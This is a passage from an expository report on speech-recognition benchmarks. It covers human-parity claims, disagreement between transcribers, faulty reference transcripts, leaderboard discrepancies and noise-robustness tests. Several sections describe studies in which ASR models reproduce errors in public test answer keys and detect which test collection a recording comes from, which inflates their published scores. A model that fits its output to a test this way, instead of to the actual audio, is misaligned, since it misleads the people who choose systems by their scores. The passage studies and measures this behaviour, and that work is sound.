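IBM used the second transcriber's checked work as the human benchmark. Its own system's error rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than that benchmark on Switchboard and 3.5 points higher on CallHome. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They had expected the human error rate to be closer to 4% on Switchboard and much higher than the measured 6.8% on CallHome.

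Picking the best of three transcribers by their scores on the test itself favours the humans. The three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, which puts IBM's system 0.2 points behind on Switchboard. On CallHome, using the average instead of the best score hardly matters, because even the worst unchecked transcript beat the system by 1.6 points. Error rates also differed more between transcribers than between each person's checked and unchecked work. Transcriber 2 did better unchecked than transcriber 1 did with a senior colleague's corrections.

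Commercial interest may have influenced both experiments. Microsoft was announcing a success, and using a vendor's ordinary transcription as the human standard gave it an easier target. The transcribers in IBM's experiment worked for Appen, which sells human transcription and had three staff among the paper's co-authors, so they had a commercial reason to do well. IBM also sells speech recognition, but it published a benchmark that its own system failed to meet, which makes its account somewhat easier to trust.

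In August 2017, Microsoft's next system matched IBM's human benchmark of 5.1% on Switchboard. Xiong and colleagues noted that its error rates on both Switchboard and CallHome were below those of Microsoft's own transcription vendor. On CallHome, however, it still made 44% more errors than Appen's best transcriber. IBM's record CallHome result matched the human figure exactly about four years later, in 2021, with some help from tuning on the test recordings.

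### Why the human figure moves

The simplest reason is that the human error rate depends on effort. Stolcke and Droppo estimated that Appen's transcribers went through the audio 12 to 18 times in all. They expected the rate to fall further with more transcribers, or if the transcribers could confer, and asked where researchers should "draw the line on human effort". A recogniser's score also depends on how much computing researchers allow, but the same system gives the same answer every time it runs under the same conditions.

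LDC had directly measured how the effort put into transcription affects agreement between transcribers. Its careful method uses several passes and strict quality control to make a transcript "as good as a human can make it" (Glenn and Strassel, 2005). LDC used its quick method for most of the Fisher calls, which supplied most of Microsoft's and IBM's training speech. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010) compared the two methods in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*. They found that transcribers agree with one another more often when they use the careful method, and that with either method they agree more on planned speech than on spontaneous speech.

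On telephone calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation, careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. The difference between 9.6% and 4.1% is 0.37 of a nine, about as much as the machines gained between their 14% plateau and the 5.8% of October 2016. A company could therefore announce parity several years earlier or later, depending on which transcribers it compared its software with.

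These figures suggest that the best systems had become more accurate than most of their own training transcripts, as Xiong and colleagues remarked. This is possible because a model trained on thousands of hours of speech can average out random mistakes in the transcripts, though it will probably copy systematic ones.

A much larger comparison gives a similar result. Mississippi State University retranscribed Switchboard, so two human transcripts of the same calls can be compared. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors*, by Zayats, Tran and colleagues, compares them over 1.3 million words and finds a difference of 5%. The Mississippi State team had put the error rate of the older transcripts at about 10%. Zayats and colleagues think part of the gap between the two figures arises because they ignored some differences in how the two projects wrote down acronyms and half-spoken words.

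Scoring conventions affect the parity result too. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored Microsoft's human and machine transcripts. They could not reproduce the published figures because the Microsoft team had not described in detail how it cleaned up the transcripts. With their own clean-up, the word error rate on Switchboard was 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for people, and on CallHome it was 12.9% and 14.0%.

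One difference is that Mansfield and colleagues counted a contraction such as "don't" as one word, which shortened the reference. That alone would raise 5.8% only to about 6.1%, so other choices must have mattered as well. On Switchboard the machine and the human transcribers stayed level. On CallHome the different clean-up rules widened the machine's lead from the 0.3 points Microsoft originally reported to 1.1, with no change in either transcript. The tests of overall word error still found no significant difference, but a test that counted which side did better on each utterance now favoured the machine.

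### What the speakers knew

Friends on the phone understand one another better than a transcriber can, because they know who and what they are talking about and can ask when they miss something. One family in the CallHome recordings kept mentioning someone called Bentsy, a name that a transcriber could not be sure how to spell from the audio alone. Microsoft's vendor wrote "Bensi" seven times, and Appen's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times.

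In casual speech, people also shorten and blur words that the listener can guess from context, so a snippet on its own can be impossible to make out. Lippmann describes a 1963 study in which Pollack and Pickett secretly recorded conversations and played listeners fragments of different lengths. Listeners got about 45% of the words wrong in fragments of 0.3 seconds, 15% at one second and 5% at two seconds.

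Appen's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's vendor had only separate segments. Stolcke and Droppo suggested that this could explain much of the gap between the vendor's 11.3% error rate on CallHome and Appen's 6.8%, because hearing the whole conversation let people get used to unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. The difference was mostly in missing words. Microsoft's vendor left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times on CallHome, compared with 20 and 18 times for Appen's best transcriber.

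We can't tell from these experiments how much of this was context and how much was extra care, since Appen's transcribers had both. Microsoft's own comparison became less even in August 2017, because the new system could use the whole call so far, while the human figure still came from people who had worked on isolated segments.

### Why CallHome was harder for machines

The error rate of IBM's system was 4.8 percentage points higher on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the best transcriber's was 1.7 points higher. Saon and colleagues gave two reasons for the system's larger increase. First, the training data included most of Switchboard's test speakers. Second, nearly all the training speech came from strangers making polite conversation, and a system trained on one style of speech tends to do badly on another.

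Stolcke and Droppo tested the first explanation. Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 5.9% for the 36 familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones, which fits IBM's theory. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, had similar rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were harder to understand. This makes a large effect from familiarity unlikely, although four people are too few to rule out a small one.

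The second explanation has better support. When Xiong and colleagues built the August 2017 system, they added 25 hours of CallHome speech to the last stage of training and gave it ten times its normal weight. This small amount of the right kind of speech lowered the individual models' error rates on CallHome by about half a point, but the system's error rate was still three points higher than the best person's.

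Some CallHome errors arose because Microsoft's software assumed a single speaker on each side of the call. In two of the test recordings, a second person joined in on one end, and the software's error rates for these two extra speakers were 37.5% and 64.7%. Excluding them raises the correlation between human and machine error rates across CallHome speakers from 0.73 to 0.80.

### The same average from different mistakes

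At first, the Microsoft team emphasised how similar the system's errors were to those of human transcribers. Both most often made mistakes on short words such as "I", "it", "and" and "that", and both had trouble with the same speakers. Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal Turing test at a signal processing conference in New Orleans in 2017. Visitors saw a reference transcript beside two faulty ones and guessed which of the two a person had produced.

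Visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most had a background in speech technology, and the researchers had told them about one telltale difference. But the test was small, and its results are compatible with a true success rate from 48% to 58%. Visitors also judged from text alone, because the audio playback did not work. Each trial showed only one utterance, so a tendency that shows up over hundreds of utterances would be hard to see.

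Counting the errors by type does reveal such a tendency. Xiong and colleagues published the breakdown with their original claim.

| Errors per 100 reference words | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong words | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Missing words | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Added words | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

On CallHome, people left out twice as many words as the machine, and the machine wrote the wrong word about 60% more often than people. Xiong and colleagues suggested that transcribers would sooner skip a word than guess at it, or that they were working to a quota. Mansfield and colleagues thought the machine's more even balance of errors came from tuning, since engineers adjust how readily a recogniser adds or drops words to minimise WER, a target transcribers don't have.

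Zayats and colleagues found the same human habit in their 1.3 million words. Apart from mishearing words, the first transcribers were four times more likely to miss a word than to add one. The words they added often corrected the grammar, as when a speaker said "put in nursing home" and the transcriber supplied the missing "a".

The best-known difference between the machine's errors and people's is the confusion of "uh" with "uh-huh". The machine wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while people did so four or five times on each. The two sound similar, but speakers say "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to carry on. The machine may have learned the error from its training data, where quickly made transcripts had mixed the two up. The error accounts for only about 0.2 points of WER.

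The differences that Mansfield and colleagues found in other words matter more. They sorted words into three groups: grammatical words such as "the", conversational words such as "um" and "uh-huh", and content words, which carry most of the meaning. People missed 8% of the conversational words on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome, while the machine missed 65% fewer. But on CallHome the machine was 80% more likely than people to get a content word wrong, and about three times as likely to add one that nobody had said. In one case it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise".

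Someone reading a transcript to find out what two people agreed would hardly notice a missing "uh-huh", but a wrong noun could mislead them. The machine's wrong words were also harder to catch, because a proofreader will probably miss a mistake that fits the sentence. Mansfield and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of text was, and found that wrong words tended to be more predictable than the words they replaced. They found a stronger effect for the machine than for people, but cautioned that their language model resembled the recogniser's own.

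A person on the phone uses "uh-huh" and "um" to judge when to speak, even without consciously noticing them, but a transcriber may well leave them out. Mansfield and colleagues concluded that a machine may need to transcribe these words better than human transcribers do before it can converse as well as a person.

### What parity on one test can show

The parity claim covered two sets of 40 speakers, all on US telephone lines, and the system's builders had designed it for exactly this kind of speech. Lippmann warned in 1997 that recognisers tuned for one collection of speech usually do worse on others. People need no retraining to go from a phone call to a news broadcast, so equal scores on one collection are weak evidence of equal ability in general.

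The comparison was also uneven, because each record-setting system combined several recognisers, while each human figure came from one transcriber and one checker. Combining transcripts also helps people. In the news tests that Lippmann described, voting cut the human error rate by half in one case and by almost three-quarters in another. IBM had three independent transcripts of every call, enough for a vote, but reported only individual results. If a vote had cut the transcribers' errors by even a fifth, people would have stayed ahead of every system until 2021 on Switchboard and for longer on CallHome. Voting would probably help less on calls than on news, because much of the disagreement on calls is about how to write down what everyone heard.

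Human performance is also an odd unit for reliability because it corresponds to very different numbers of nines on different tasks. The transcribers in Microsoft's test had 1.23 nines on Switchboard and 0.95 on CallHome, while Lippmann's listeners had about four on strings of digits. The best digit recogniser of 1994 had more than two nines and still made 80 times as many errors as people. Microsoft's 2016 system matched people on telephone conversation with 1.24 nines. Human parity would therefore be a very demanding standard for a product that reads back account numbers, but it would allow an error in about every ninth word of a transcript of two friends talking.

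The second nine on conversation, a WER of 1%, may not have a clear meaning. Zayats and colleagues report LDC's finding that 95% of the disagreements between its most careful transcribers were "judgment calls", involving contractions, fast or unclear speech, and places where speakers stumbled or restarted. Two careful transcripts differ on about 4% of words, so by that finding only about 0.2% of words were plain mistakes, which would give careful people 2.7 nines on the words that have a definite answer. The 0.2% is probably too low, because fast or unclear speech often does have a right answer that the listener failed to hear. Still, most of the 4% seems to come from choices about what to write. A system with a WER of 1% on conversation would have to make nearly all of those choices as the reference transcribers did, and it could learn to do that without recognizing speech any better.

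## Faulty answer keys and models fitted to public tests

By 2026, some recognisers had become good at reproducing the reference transcripts of two public tests, even where the transcripts disagree with the recordings. These tests have largely replaced Switchboard, and researchers found the problem while companies were announcing word error rates close to 2%. Judging how much of that progress is real requires checking the tests as well as the systems.

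### The tests that replaced Switchboard

LibriSpeech (2015) consists of recordings of volunteers reading out-of-copyright books. Its test recordings have an easy half, called "clean", with 2,620 utterances, and a harder half with 2,939. In *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026), Inscribe, which makes a transcription app, reports that the recogniser built into Apple's current software has a WER of 2.12% on the clean half and 4.56% on the harder one. VoxPopuli (2021) contains speeches from the European Parliament.

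Each test set covers only one kind of speech, so two organisations publish averages over several. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched the Open ASR Leaderboard in September 2023. It scores models on public test sets, puts every transcript through the same normaliser, and averages the error rates with equal weight for each set. It ranks models separately on long recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) explains that some models cut long recordings into pieces to save time, which can change the transcript.

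Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI products, started an index called AA-WER in September 2025 and rebuilt it in February 2026. The index covers about eight hours of English. Half the score comes from AgentTalk, a private set of 469 recordings in which people read out scripted requests they might make to a voice assistant or call centre. A quarter comes from VoxPopuli and a quarter from six corporate earnings calls, both with corrected transcripts.

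The two averages gave very different pictures of the same year.

| Date in 2026 | Average | System | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | AA-WER | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.3% |
| March | Open ASR | Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% |
| July | Open ASR | NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 5.63% |
| July | AA-WER | OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 3.31% |
| August | AA-WER | Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% |
| September | AA-WER | StepFun StepAudio 3 ASR | 1.7% |
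| Late November | AA-WER | Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7% |
| Late November | AA-WER | ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% |

The February score comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026). Cohere's first place is the company's own claim, reported in The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*. NVIDIA's score comes from a sales page, *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available* (2026), that still listed Canary-Qwen as the most accurate open model in July, although Cohere's had a lower error rate. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* gives OpenAI's score, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER with 2.6% error rate* (2026) gives Google's.

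The September record did not last. Artificial Analysis announced on 22 September that StepAudio 3 had taken first place with a word error rate of 1.7%, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed the same model at 2.5%. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* lists no new version of the index after May, so a change in scoring does not obviously explain the difference. The rise from 1.7% to 2.5% is a loss of 0.17 of a nine, more than the gain from February's 2.3% to September's 1.7%.

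The lowest score in November was still 1.7%, from a different company. Scribe v2's score had meanwhile moved from 2.3% to 2.2%, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had revised its normaliser twice in the spring. Measured from 2.2%, the best score improved by 0.11 of a nine in nine months, or about 0.15 a year. That is faster than the 0.09 a year on Switchboard when neural networks were taking over. But nearly 70 entries are scored on the same eight hours of audio, and the best of so many scores on a small test is bound to be partly luck.

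Live transcription is less accurate than transcription of complete recordings. Artificial Analysis (2026) tests live systems on the same recordings. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026), the lowest error rate in October was 2.5%, from a Microsoft model that finished 0.13 seconds after the speaker. Microsoft's model for complete recordings had an error rate of 2.0%, which is better by about a tenth of a nine.

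### Why one year yields both 5% and 2%

Much of the gap between the two averages probably comes from errors in the reference transcripts. When Artificial Analysis corrected the transcripts by hand, the average model's WER fell by 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and by 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Each set counts for a quarter of the index, so the corrections lowered the average model's overall WER by about 2.3 points. Adding that to Scribe v2's 2.3% gives 4.6%, which is close to the best Open ASR average. The estimate is rough because the corrections helped some models much more than others and the company improved its normaliser in the same release.

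The recordings differ too. Scribe v2 had a WER of 1.6% on AgentTalk, 1.8% on VoxPopuli and 4.1% on the earnings calls. AgentTalk counts for as much as the other two together, and its speech is fairly easy to recognise. Participants read from a script, three-quarters of the recordings use a natural speaking voice, and about 70% come from quiet rooms. Artificial Analysis also dropped a set of meeting recordings called AMI, because it could not correct the transcripts without making many judgement calls. Dropping them may have made the index easier as well as cleaner.

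If the two averages differed only in difficulty, they would at least rank the models in the same order, but they don't.

| Model | Open ASR average | AA-WER, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 4.6% |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 5.63% | 4.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | above 5.42% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | above 5.42% | 4.1%, 4.5% or 10.1% |

Cohere's model beat Scribe v2 on the Open ASR Leaderboard, but it makes about twice as many errors as Scribe v2 on AA-WER. Whisper, a model from 2023, also trails Cohere's on the leaderboard average. On AA-WER, Whisper matches or slightly beats Cohere's model on two of three hosting services and falls behind it on the third. All three services run the same published Whisper model, yet their scores span 0.39 of a nine. Artificial Analysis does not explain the spread, which may come from how each service splits long recordings.

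Artificial Analysis cut the earnings calls into pieces of about 30 seconds for Canary-Qwen, which cannot take long recordings, and this may have hurt its results. But the reversal could also have happened because some of the models at the top of the Open ASR Leaderboard had adapted to the public test sets, including their mistakes.

### Correcting the Switchboard transcript

Faulty transcripts had already distorted scores on Switchboard. For their 2022 audit, Faria and colleagues hired a professional linguist to check the official transcript against the recordings. The linguist could consult four transcripts from human transcription services but no recogniser's output, so the corrections could not favour any system under test.

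Most of the changes undid a mistake made by a script distributed with the test. The script rewrote every contraction as separate words, so "I'm" became "I am" regardless of which the speaker had said, and one misheard contraction could count as two errors. The table shows the effect when Faria and colleagues replaced the official transcript with the corrected one and changed nothing else.

| System | Official transcript | Corrected transcript | Points removed | Gain in nines |
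|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Watson (older model) | 12.20% | 10.42% | 1.78 | 0.07 |
| Google | 10.86% | 8.65% | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Amazon | 8.05% | 5.65% | 2.40 | 0.15 |
| Microsoft | 7.95% | 6.08% | 1.87 | 0.12 |
| IBM's research system | 4.39% | 2.72% | 1.67 | 0.21 |

Errors in the reference transcript raised every system's word error rate by roughly the same amount, between 1.7 and 2.4 points. That was a small part of Watson's measured error but more than a third of the error of IBM's research system. For the research system, correcting the transcript gained nearly three times as many nines as all the progress in the Switchboard record between 2017 and 2021. As recognisers improve, a fixed number of transcript mistakes hides more of their progress.

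The corrected transcript also changes the comparison with people. Under the most lenient scoring rules, the two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%, and IBM's research system had 2.30%. The comparison slightly favors IBM's system, because it received the start and end of each utterance and the people did not.

Commercial recognisers still wrote more wrong words than people did. Of the words human transcribers wrote, 97.2% to 97.5% were correct, compared with 93.0% to 96.4% for commercial software working on whole files and 98.1% for IBM's research system. Two other human services had error rates of about 12% and 13%, but about the same share of the words they wrote was correct as for the other transcribers, so their errors were mostly omissions.

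Faria and colleagues then asked how low the error rate could go if a recogniser always picked the best of its own candidates. They took a standard recogniser with a WER of about 6%, added the 28 test words missing from its vocabulary, and had it list up to 10,000 alternatives for each phrase. A program then chose the alternative closest to the reference, which gave a WER of 0.18%, or 2.7 nines. This suggests that the right words were nearly always among the candidates and that the difficulty was in choosing between them. But with so many alternatives, the program could also match mistakes that remained in the reference, so the result doesn't prove that the corrected transcript is that accurate.

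### The VoxPopuli audit and the floor it reveals

VoxPopuli has a different problem, which is that some of its reference transcripts don't match what the speakers said. One speaker says "Thank you, Mr President, I have another complaint", and the reference omits the thanks. Another reference has "third counties" where the speaker said "third countries". In a third, a speaker votes on "more than 1 amendments", when the number was 1,600.

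In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, which sells voice products, looked for such errors without paying people to listen to every clip. They ran four recognisers whose transcripts stay close to the audio, and flagged a place in the reference only when all four contradicted it in the same way. This produced 1,113 flags, covering about 3% of the words, in 745 clips, or 40% of the total. Just over half were wrong words, and the rest were missing or extra ones. To check the method, they compared a subset with corrections that Artificial Analysis had made by hand, and 93% of the flags matched one.

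A recogniser that wrote down exactly what every speaker said would therefore have a WER of about 3%, or 1.5 nines, against the official VoxPopuli transcript. It could score lower only by reproducing some of the transcript's mistakes. On the corrected version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a WER of 1.7% in February 2026, lower than an exact transcript could score on the original.

Reproducing the mistakes improves a score long before it gets near 3%. A model that repeats 18% of them gains about 0.5 points (0.18 × 3), and one that repeats 30% gains 0.9. It also makes its transcripts worse, so the published score is wrong in two ways. Let k be the share of reference words that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a model copies, and m its ordinary mistakes. If the ordinary mistakes fall on other words,

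published score = m + k(1 − c)

true error rate = m + kc = published score − k + 2kc

If the reference error rate k is 3%, a model that scores 5.4% and copies 30% of the reference errors has a true error rate of 4.2%. A model that scores 6.5% but copies only 2% of them has a true error rate of 3.6%, so it is the better transcriber despite its worse score. These two models are hypothetical, but all the numbers lie within the ranges that Hume's researchers measured.

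Whisper Large v3 copies almost none of the transcripts' errors, so the formula predicts that correcting them will lower its WER more than most models'. When Artificial Analysis corrected the VoxPopuli transcripts, Whisper's WER fell by 5.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the average model.

### Three ways to catch a model following the answer key

Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open models, which anyone can download and run. Each test measures how often a model writes the same thing as the reference transcript in places where the recording alone gives no reason to.

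The simplest test counts how many of the flagged errors in VoxPopuli each model reproduced. The six models with the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, from 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the flagged errors. The other five, with error rates of 6.5% or more, reproduced at most 10%. Four of those five had also served as the panel that flagged the errors, which would have automatically given them a copying rate of zero, so the researchers scored each one only on errors that the other three had flagged.

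The panel method probably understates copying, because it misses any error that the panel also made. The same six models reproduced 38% to 52% of the errors that people had marked by hand, and the other five reproduced 7% to 19%.

Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that, on the clip about 1,600 amendments, four of the models wrote "1" or "one", as the reference does. A recogniser is unlikely to mishear "one thousand six hundred" that way.

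In another test, researchers silenced every mention of a number in a recording, plus 0.12 seconds on each side, and checked whether the model still wrote the exact number. They chose numbers because the surrounding words usually give little clue to them. On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models recovered the missing number in about 30% to 40% of cases.

Most of that 30% to 40% may have nothing to do with the test. LibriSpeech consists of readings from old books, and a model may know the text of a book or guess a number from the rest of the sentence. Several models recovered numbers only slightly more often on the public recordings than on new ones.

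Recovery was lower on VoxPopuli. Cohere's model had the highest rate, 27%, and several others recovered between 10% and 15%. To test whether the models were only guessing from the text, the researchers looked separately at the two-thirds of the numbers that were hardest to predict from it. Guessing should have led to lower recovery on these, but Cohere's model recovered 36%, and three others also did better than on the full set. The group had only 62 numbers, so each one changes a model's rate by 1.6 percentage points, and the exact rates are uncertain.

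The last test concerns spelling. "Mr" and "Mister" sound the same, but VoxPopuli always uses "Mr" and LibriSpeech always uses "Mister". A model that always writes "Mr" will be right on VoxPopuli and wrong on LibriSpeech, and one that switches at random will be right about half the time on each. To measure how well a model matched its spelling to the collection, the researchers took the lower of its two success rates. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%, so they had evidently learned to identify the collection from the sound of the recording.

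LibriSpeech uses both "anyone" and "any one", depending on the book. Eight models scored above 50% at matching the reference spelling there too, which suggests that they could tell apart groups of recordings within a single collection, or even individual recordings.

### Checking the result with cloned voices and fresh recordings

High copying rates could have an innocent cause, such as a speaker mumbling the opening words or parliamentary language being so predictable that a model fills it in. To rule this out, the researchers used speech synthesis to produce each sentence in a copy of a test speaker's voice, in the voice of someone from newer recordings, and in a stock synthetic voice. To make sure the speech was intelligible, they kept a clip only if at least one of the 11 models transcribed it perfectly.

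The newer voices came from European Parliament recordings of June 2026 and from 14 people who had recently begun reading for LibriVox, the volunteer project behind LibriSpeech. All were recorded too late to be in any model's training data.

On the clip that opens with "Thank you, Mr President", six of the 11 models dropped the thanks when transcribing the original recording. Five dropped it in the copy of a test speaker's voice, one in the newer parliamentary voice, and none in the stock voice. The words were audible in all four versions, so the voice caused the difference.

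Lebryk and colleagues also changed the audio around the flagged errors without altering the voice. In one version they cut the clip to a few words around the error, and in another they added eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end.

| Model | Reference errors copied, full clip | Clip cut to nearby words | Conversation added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% |
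| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| IBM Granite-Speech | 21% | 12% | 20% |
| Boson AI Higgs-Audio | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet v2 | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| The other five models | 2–9% | 5–9% | 2–4% |

Adding conversational speech to the recordings left the flagged words unchanged, but every model except Granite then wrote what the speaker had said in most of the cases where it had previously copied the answer key's error. These five models could therefore already recognise the words. Adding VoxPopuli audio to sentences in the newer parliamentary voices had the opposite effect, raising copying by 4 to 10 percentage points in the same five models.

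The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on the models' internal activity. The researchers recorded how a model's activity changed when they added VoxPopuli audio to a clip, compared with ordinary audiobook speech, and averaged the difference over 22 pairs. They then removed that pattern from a single layer of the network while the model transcribed the real test. Copying fell by 82% to 92% in the Cohere, Canary and Parakeet models. Their error rates rose when measured against the official transcript but fell by 25% to 40% against the corrected one. These results cover only clips with flagged errors, so the improvement over the whole test would be smaller. The method did nothing for Phi-4, and it damaged Higgs-Audio's output before it could reduce the copying.

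### How the models may have learned it

Overlap between training and test data does not seem to cause the copying. In the version of VoxPopuli that Hugging Face distributes, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training portion, but the high-copying models reproduced 22% of the errors from those speakers and 26% of the errors from the rest.

The amount of training speech may matter more. Most of the models that copied a lot were trained on less than a million hours, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which copied little, was trained on 40 million. A public collection makes up a larger share of a small training set, so a model trained on a small set may learn the collection's spelling and editing conventions more thoroughly. This is a guess based on a handful of models, and their developers do not disclose enough about the training data to test it. Lebryk and colleagues also list memorised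 test data and selecting the model version that scores best as possible causes, but could not distinguish between them.

A developer who trains on the public part of VoxPopuli and releases the version with the best test score may end up with a model that copies errors in the answer key, without cheating or ever looking at a wrong transcript.

### How far the Hume result reaches

The copying seems to do little damage outside the tests. Models that dropped the thanks on the official recording transcribed it when unfamiliar voices said it, and the researchers concluded that the fitted behaviour is largely confined to audio that resembles the test. Someone who bought one of these models to transcribe meetings would probably not find invented "1"s in place of 1,600. The main harm to the buyer is that the published score was a poor guide to which model to choose.

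The gap between the models also narrowed on recordings nobody had trained on. On parliamentary speeches from June 2026, the six high-copying models reproduced 12% to 19% of the errors in the published transcripts, and the other five reproduced 7% to 14%. Parliament tidies up speech in its transcripts in predictable ways, so even a model that has never seen the test can be expected to match some of the errors. On these figures, perhaps half of the errors the six models copied on the official test were matches of this kind.

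The study covers only open models and two collections of read or formal speech. The researchers did not test the commercial services that lead AA-WER, so the results give no evidence about them either way. Hume AI also has an interest in the conclusion, because it has built its own private benchmark and recommends private tests to buyers. But it published its scripts and the models' raw output, and its flags gave nearly the same ranking of models as Artificial Analysis's hand-made corrections.

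Hugging Face has since added a "Benchmark fitting" page to the leaderboard that shows how often each model copies VoxPopuli errors and switches spellings. Readers can now see, next to each score, how much of it may come from the answer key.

### Private test sets

The usual way to stop developers fitting models to a test is to keep its recordings secret. On 6 May 2026, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* announced 11 private English test sets, totalling about 30 hours. Appen, whose transcribers had set IBM's human benchmark in 2017, supplied seven. DataoceanAI, another company that sells speech data, supplied the other four, which contain about two-thirds of the audio. The speakers have five national accents. A third of the audio is people reading scripts, and the rest is unscripted conversation.

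Developers never receive the recordings. They submit a model, which Hugging Face runs on its own computers. Hugging Face publishes averages for scripted speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set, to keep developers from tuning a model to one supplier's style. The two suppliers count equally in the overall private average, regardless of how much audio each provided.

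Both suppliers also sell training data to the companies that build recognisers. Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, pointed this out in a comment on the announcement and urged extra caution about mixing the private sets into the evaluation. He added that good open datasets go unused because their creators have no sales teams to promote them.

Hugging Face had partly anticipated the objection. It had asked both companies not to give these recordings to their clients, but acknowledged that a customer could still gain from buying similar data, with the same kind of microphones, scripts and transcription rules. Using two suppliers limits the advantage for customers of either one. One of the organisers replied to Chu that he agreed completely, and that the leaderboard's default average leaves out the private sets for this reason. Users can switch them on and see how the ranking changes. He added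 that anyone can propose a dataset.

The reply addresses the suppliers' conflict of interest but not the original problem. The default average still uses only public sets, including VoxPopuli with its uncorrected transcripts, so a developer who wants first place still has a strong reason to fit models to them. Private sets would help more if they determined the ranking, but they would then have to come from suppliers that sell nothing to the contestants.

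AgentTalk counts towards its index's headline score, and Artificial Analysis made the recordings itself, so no supplier's customers have an advantage. Its weakness is that most of the systems on AA-WER are commercial services that run on their owners' computers, so Artificial Analysis has to send those companies the audio to test them. The companies never see the reference transcripts, but the recordings stay secret only if the companies don't keep them.

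## Controlled tests with noise, distance and phone lines

Even a secret test with a perfect answer key gives only an average over its recordings, so a buyer cannot use it to predict what will happen when a speaker steps back from the microphone or calls from a mobile phone. To find out, researchers take speech that a system already transcribes well, change one condition and score the new transcript. The words and the speaker stay the same, so any extra errors come from the change.

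Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran controlled tests in *Back to Basics* using WildASR, a benchmark that covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They work for Boson AI, which sells speech products, and tested seven systems from other developers.

### What each change does to the sound

The English part starts from 947 recordings. Some are of people reading sentences aloud, from a public collection called FLEURS, and the rest are of spontaneous conversations. The researchers used software to alter each recording in five ways.

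- Echo, or reverberation, is sound that reaches the microphone after bouncing off the walls. It arrives late and smears each speech sound into the next. The simulated rooms took 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 seconds for a sound to fade by 60 decibels.
- Distance weakens the sound that comes straight from the mouth, while the reflections stay about as strong, so short consonants get lost. The researchers kept the room fixed and put the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres away.
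- Phone lines discard the higher pitches. The test used G.711, the standard for landlines and internet calls, and GSM, from older mobile networks, which compresses the sound harder.
- Clipping happens when speech is too loud for the equipment, which flattens the peaks of the waveform and adds a harsh distortion. WildASR flattens the top 40% of amplitude values.
- Noise gaps are three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, inserted between stretches of speech. They cover none of the words.

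The table gives English word error rates and, in brackets, the nines lost relative to the clean recording. The medians are calculated from the paper's results for each system.

| Condition | Read speech, average of seven systems | Read speech, median system | Conversation, average of seven systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.1% | 3.6% | 19.9% |
| Echo | 9.5% (0.36) | 5.1% (0.15) | 31.9% (0.20) |
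| Distance | 15.8% (0.59) | 6.5% (0.26) | 26.0% (0.12) |
| G.711 phone line | 10.4% (0.40) | 4.2% (0.07) | 20.5% (0.01) |
| GSM phone line | 5.2% (0.10) | 4.3% (0.08) | 22.9% (0.06) |
| Noise gaps | 6.7% (0.21) | 5.5% (0.18) | 87.6% (0.64) |
| Clipping | 15.6% (0.58) | 8.5% (0.37) | 30.6% (0.19) |

Moving the microphone away from the speaker reduced reliability on read speech by an average of 0.59 of a nine. The fall in word error rate from 14% to 5.1% on Switchboard raised reliability by only 0.44 of a nine. The tests and systems differ, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

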